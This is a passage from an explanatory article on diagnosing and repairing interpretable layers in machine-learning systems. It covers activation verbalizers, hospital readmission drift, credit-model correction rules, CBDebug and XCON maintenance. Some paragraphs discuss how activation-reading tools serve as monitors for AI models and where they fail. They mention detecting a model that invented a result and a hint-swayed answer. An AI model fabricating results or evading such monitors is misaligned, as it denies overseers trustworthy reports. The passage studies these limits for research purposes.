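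The score also covers the whole description, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines what it indicates about each claim. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the possibility that a model that answers questions about activations might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Its answers would then add nothing to what a person could learn by reading the text.

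### What the translations reveal

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. In one test, the model had to determine a blog author's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had picked up but couldn't report when asked directly. This advantage may shrink with better models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

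Another test examined whether the description revealed what caused an answer. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with the square next to a wrong option. Bazzani and Mossing removed the misleading square to see whether the wrong answer changed. They also had a language model judge, from the description alone, whether the square had influenced the answer. Scores stopped improving after 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised them meaningfully. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They also cite a 2026 study in which several techniques for reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing a prompt would change the model's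 behavior.

That fits poorly with Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, which did predict the use of hints. The tests used different models and hints, but the tools also differ. Researchers train a probe to answer one question, while a verbalizer's output is limited to a few short phrases, and its training rewards whatever helps reconstruction. A hospital might do better to use a probe for a specific worry and a verbalizer's descriptions to look for problems nobody has thought of.

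The descriptions often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by adding a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they had used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are hard to prove false. This is a measured example of training on text making it less informative. Even without these rewards and penalties, longer training made the descriptions worse at revealing the historical period of a book and the techniques behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction was still improving.

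*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the training goal instead. A description usually fits many possible activations, and two different ranges of activations can have the same average. The new method rewards the verbalizer for conveying the whole range, rather than for a single best guess as the original method does. On three families of models, this limited the growth of false claims and bad writing during training while keeping the gains in useful information.

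Lindsey writes that Anthropic is beginning to base production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Running a verbalizer on every word of a long transcript also takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text. This made it easier to detect that a model had invented a result, since the signs were present throughout the invented passage, but harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one point.

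Updates also complicate drift monitoring, because developers train a verbalizer on the activations of one network. If the hospital retrained that network and ran both versions on the same stored notes, the descriptions might differ because the new network processes the notes differently, or because the verbalizer is inaccurate on activations it wasn't trained on. Staff would find this harder to settle than a difference in named symbols, where they can check whether the patients in the notes live alone.

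## Correcting the layer after drift is found

Reading stored notes is also a good way to start a repair. Suppose the hospital adopts a new template for its notes, and the share of patients marked as living alone falls from 30 to 18 percent. Staff read 200 notes for which the network answered "no". If 30 percent of patients still live alone, staff should find about 29 of them in these notes, and the network needs fixing. If staff find almost none, fewer patients live alone than before. The four risks in the table may then still be correct, and the hospital needs to make fewer calls but doesn't need to repair the network.

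### Matching the repair to the fault

| Repair | What it fixes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a symbol for one patient | A misread note, for that patient only | Ask the patient |
| Change a risk or a rule | Concept drift that affects all patients with the same symbols alike | Compare the new risk with later outcomes of patients who got no call |
| Add or redefine a symbol | A cause that no symbol covers | Compare the symbol with human labels, and test whether it improves predictions for later patients |
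| Retrain the network that sets the symbols | Covariate drift that makes the network misread notes | Compare its symbols with human labels on recent notes |
| Retrain everything | Several of these faults at once | All of these checks |

Correcting one patient's symbols takes seconds but leaves the fault in the network. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* that similar errors can then recur on new data, so the nurse would have to keep making the same correction.

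Changing a rule lasts longer. If the new heart drug lowers the risk for heart-failure patients who live alone from 35 to 28 percent, the hospital can change that one number and leave the other three alone. Guo and colleagues call this kind of repair "surgical editing". The hospital can make the change quickly, but verifying it is slow. The hospital would need the outcomes of about 350 patients who got no call to have an 80 percent chance of telling a true risk of 28 percent from one of 35 percent, and each outcome takes thirty days.

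If the predicted risks are all too high or all too low, the hospital can recalibrate them by adjusting every prediction to match a new overall rate, without changing the order of the patients. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) suggests considering this before retraining. Analysts first try an idealized recalibration that they couldn't use in practice. If it removes most of the error, a usable version is worth building. The paper presents this order of steps as conceptual guidance and has not validated it.

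Retraining the network requires labels for recent notes but no outcomes, so the hospital could do it within days. The table can stay the same if the symbols keep their meaning. Retraining everything can fix several faults at once, but makes it harder to tell afterwards which fault caused the alarm. It also uses outcomes that the nurses' calls have changed.

### Readable corrections to an outdated credit model

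Rules can also describe what a retrained model has learned. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, tried this on data from Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders. They used XGBoost models, which are hard to read, and trained one on loans from the second quarter of 2006, before the financial crisis, and another on loans from the second quarter of 2010.

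They then scored the 2010 loans with both models and fitted 15 simple rules, plus a constant, to the difference between the two scores. Adding this correction layer to the old model approximates the new one:

new score ≈ old score + correction

Each rule has one condition and a weight ψ between 0 and 1, which the researchers convert to points:

points = −*a* ln(ψ / (1 − ψ))

Here *a* only sets the scale. Negative points mean that the 2006 model rated such borrowers too favorably for 2010. These are some of the rules:

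| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Every loan (the constant) | +1.71 |
| Credit score below 706 | −1.98 |
| Interest rate of at least 5.25 but below 6 percent | −2.92 |
| Single-family home | −1.05 |
| Debt-to-income ratio of at least 43 percent | −0.87 |
| Loan to buy a home | +0.70 |

A reader has to add up all the rules that apply. If a borrower with a low credit score buys a single-family home and no other rule applies, the correction is 1.71 − 1.98 − 1.05 + 0.70 = −0.62. If the same borrower buys a condominium, the correction is +0.43. The new model then rates this borrower more favorably than the old one did, despite the penalty for the credit score.

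Among borrowers with scores below 706, the default rate fell from 6.36 percent in 2006 to 2.77 percent in 2010, mainly because lenders had become much stricter after the crisis and the borrowers in this group had better finances in other respects. Given the 2010 borrowers' details, the 2006 model predicted a default rate of only 2.4 percent. The change in who got loans (covariate drift, in the hospital's terms) therefore lowered the rate by about four points, which hid a slight increase in risk among borrowers with the same recorded details (concept drift).

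This calculation assumes that the old model was accurate for this group in 2006 and that the data contain everything lenders looked at. If lenders in 2010 also turned people away for unrecorded reasons, the risk for otherwise identical borrowers rose by more than the calculated amount.

It also needs only the old model's predictions and the actual defaults, not the rules. Lesnik and Schäfer accept that direct measurement can sometimes reveal the same thing. They argue that rules help when many factors change together, because an analyst who compares only loans that match on every factor soon runs out of loans.

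A reader needs background knowledge to interpret the rule with the largest penalty. American mortgage rates were mostly above 6 percent in spring 2006 and around 5 percent in spring 2010. A rate of 5.5 percent was therefore low in 2006 but high in 2010, when lenders probably charged it to riskier customers. The rule is easy to read, but it may reflect a change in which borrowers paid that rate rather than a change in any borrower's risk.

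On held-out 2010 loans, the old model with the correction layer came close to the new model's AUC and matched the default rates in five credit score bands. The layer doesn't speed up the repair, because the team must train the new model before fitting the rules. Lesnik and Schäfer see the layer mainly as a diagnostic tool, and suggest adding it to a current model to simulate another crisis like 2008. The evidence comes from one dataset and one pair of dates, and both authors work at Stratyfy, a vendor in this field. They did not test whether credit analysts draw better conclusions with the rules than without them.

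### Removing a symbol and retraining

A diagnosis may show that the system should never have used a certain symbol. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) explains why deleting it may not be enough. The remaining symbols may still carry part of its information, and a model that relied on it heavily may perform badly without it.

CBDebug is for models that learn their own symbols and display each one as a phrase or a set of typical image patches. An expert marks the unwanted symbols, such as "beach" in a model that identifies birds. The software records how strongly each training photo activates those symbols, then gives more weight to photos that show a species against an unusual background.

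Suppose 45 of 50 waterbirds appear over water and 45 of 50 land birds over land. If someone shuffled the species labels at random, each combination of bird and background would have about 25 photos. CBDebug trains a classifier to tell the real pairings from the shuffled ones. From η, the classifier's probability that a pairing is shuffled, it calculates the photo's weight:

weight = η / (1 − η)

In this example, each photo with a common pairing gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and each photo with a rare one gets 25/5, or 5. Each pairing then counts as 25 photos, so the background no longer helps to predict the species. The ten rare photos carry half the total weight, which can make training unstable. CBDebug therefore also edits some of the common photos, for instance by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

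Enouen and Galhotra measured accuracy in the group where a model did worst, such as waterbirds on land. This is a good check for other repairs too. CBDebug raised accuracy in that group by up to 26 percent over the original model. The benchmarks contained known misleading clues, so the results are better evidence about repairing a fault than about finding one. The expert has to keep or remove a symbol for the whole task, even if it misleads the model about only one species.

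Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of the retraining. When someone corrects the labels of a symbol in the training data, their method estimates the parameters that full retraining would have produced:

θ_new ≈ θ − *H*⁻¹ Σ (∇ℓ_corrected − ∇ℓ_old)

Each ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss for one training case, computed with either the corrected or the old label, and *H* describes how sharply the total loss curves. The formula is exact for a simple average. For example, if 70 of 200 patients are recorded as returning, the estimated risk is 35 percent. If 10 of those returns were clerical errors, correcting them changes the slopes by 10 in total. Since *H* is 200, the new estimate is 0.35 − 10/200, or 30 percent. For a neural network, the result is approximate and should be less reliable the more the data have changed.

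The method updates the network first and then the decision formula, because the formula's inputs have changed. It can also delete a symbol. Lin and colleagues write that it extends directly to new symbols, but they work out only deletion.

### When the cause has no symbol

Adding a symbol is harder because somebody has to realize that one is missing. Suppose the hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month, of whom 400 have heart failure, and 280 of those 400 live with other people. Then a new disease adds 100 patients a month, who all live with family and have a 50 percent risk of returning. The disease causes breathlessness and swollen legs, so the network marks 60 of them as having heart failure and gives the other 40 neither symbol.

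The share of patients marked with heart failure rises from 40 to 42 percent, too little for the hospital's statistical test to distinguish from chance. The outcomes are misleading too:

| Row of the table | Patients before | New patients | Readmission rate before | Readmission rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, lives with others | 280 | 60 | 25% | 29.4% |
| Neither symbol | 420 | 40 | 10% | 13.5% |

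The disease has been recorded as heart failure in some patients and not recorded at all in others. An analyst could easily mistake this for heart failure becoming more dangerous and raise the risk in that row from 25 to 29 percent. That change matches the new data, but it makes the prediction worse for the 280 patients whose risk has not changed and leaves it far too low for the 60 new patients. At 29 percent, nobody in the row gets a call.

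Changing the four risks can't solve this, because the table doesn't separate the new patients from the others. With a symbol for the disease, the hospital could give the new patients a risk of 50 percent and leave the old figures unchanged. Adding the symbol would require doctors to define the disease, people to label notes, and the hospital to wait for outcomes. Each new yes/no symbol also doubles the number of rows. If the 100 new patients were spread evenly over four new rows, the estimated risk in each row would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

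Espinosa Zarlenga points out that designers can't easily identify in advance every symbol they will need. After retraining, a hidden channel could learn to assign the new patients a higher risk based on the wording of their notes. The nurses would then call the right people, but the screen would still show "heart failure", so nobody would learn from it that there was a new disease.

Feng and colleagues' readmission system, in which a language model proposes the questions, might find a suitable new symbol sooner, but it would still need enough outcomes to test that symbol. Until then, the best clue is probably in the notes of patients who returned despite a low predicted risk. Staff could read those notes and look for something the symbols leave out.

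### What XCON cost to maintain

The expert systems of the 1980s give some idea of the long-term work of maintaining a symbolic layer. XCON, first called R1, checked customers' orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how the parts should fit together. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how it grew from about 250 rules in April 1979 to 750 that September. Adding rules one problem at a time had left many of them redundant and the whole set hard to follow. A rewrite in 1980 cut the number of rules to 500, but it had risen to 850 by December.

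*R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) puts XCON at 2,500 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about twelve changed rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Much of the growth had little to do with mistakes. Of 2,500 rules added after the prototype, about half refined what the program already did, 35 percent covered new types of computer, and 15 percent covered new tasks, such as laying out cables (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, *Expert Systems*, 1986).

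Digital planned a group of 12 people for the first year in which it maintained XCON itself. Five looked after the program, three collected data on components, three improved the flow of information between departments, and one managed the group. The five maintainers each needed about three months to learn the rule language. Bobrow and colleagues estimated that turning the prototype into a product took over 50 person-years in total. They judged the high cost of maintenance well worth it, because XCON configured more than 97 percent of VAX-11 orders and saved Digital money.

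Part of this work was diagnosing problems. From May to December 1980, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. McDermott found that the causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of components, errors in the order data, and misunderstandings by the person who filed the report. So only about two in five reports called for a change to the rules.

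Learned rules avoid some of this work. Software can refit the weights of 15 rules without anyone interviewing experts, and most learned layers are far smaller than XCON. But Digital's problem was easier in other ways. It knew when it was launching a new product, and an engineer could check a finished configuration for mistakes. A hospital gets no such notice when the causes of readmission change, and it can't tell from one patient's return whether a predicted risk of 35 percent was right.

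People still have to define new symbols, label examples and trace each alarm to its cause. Digital's experience with XCON also suggests that a collection of rules can become hard to maintain even when each rule is readable. In response, the company introduced a new rule language and divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialize.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports similar rates of change for some telephone equipment at AT&T. The system stored product knowledge as descriptions that software checked for contradictions, which made the knowledge easier to maintain. In the hospital, such a check could catch a new rule that contradicts an old one, but not a risk that is out of date.

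### Edits inside a feedback loop

A correct edit can create new drift. When the heart drug lowers the readmission risk for heart-failure patients who live alone to 28 percent, the hospital updates the table. Their row falls below the 30 percent threshold, so they stop getting calls. Calls previously cut readmissions from 35 to 20 percent. If they still cut them in the same proportion, 16 percent of these patients were returning with calls, and 28 percent return without them. A monitor would register a sharp rise just after the edit, and staff might wrongly reverse the edit.

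The patients are also worse off. The prediction is now right, but the threshold turns it into a decision that causes 12 more readmissions per 100 patients. The hospital can foresee the change in calls by running the edited table on stored symbols before using it. To measure the effect on patients, the hospital could introduce the edit on randomly chosen wards first.

Corrections by nurses can cause drift more gradually. Lin and colleagues propose adding corrected cases to the training data, so that the network stops repeating its errors. But if the nurses discover errors only during calls, they will find patients wrongly marked as living alone and miss patients with heart failure wrongly marked as not living alone, because nobody phones them. Every correction will then change a "yes" to a "no". A network trained on these corrections will mark fewer patients as living alone, so fewer will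 get calls, and the remaining errors will be even harder to find. The hospital could prevent this by also checking a random sample of patients whom the network marked "no".

People may also adapt to an edit. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, a data scientist at a large bank describes customers who could raise their loan limits by using their accounts more. The bank added other factors to limit the effect, and its final score now gives 85 percent of the weight to a credit bureau's score and 15 percent to its own, so a customer who raises the bank's own score by 40 points raises the final score by only 6. It is unclear from the interview how well this worked. Customers who want a bigger loan now have more reason to influence what the credit bureau records.
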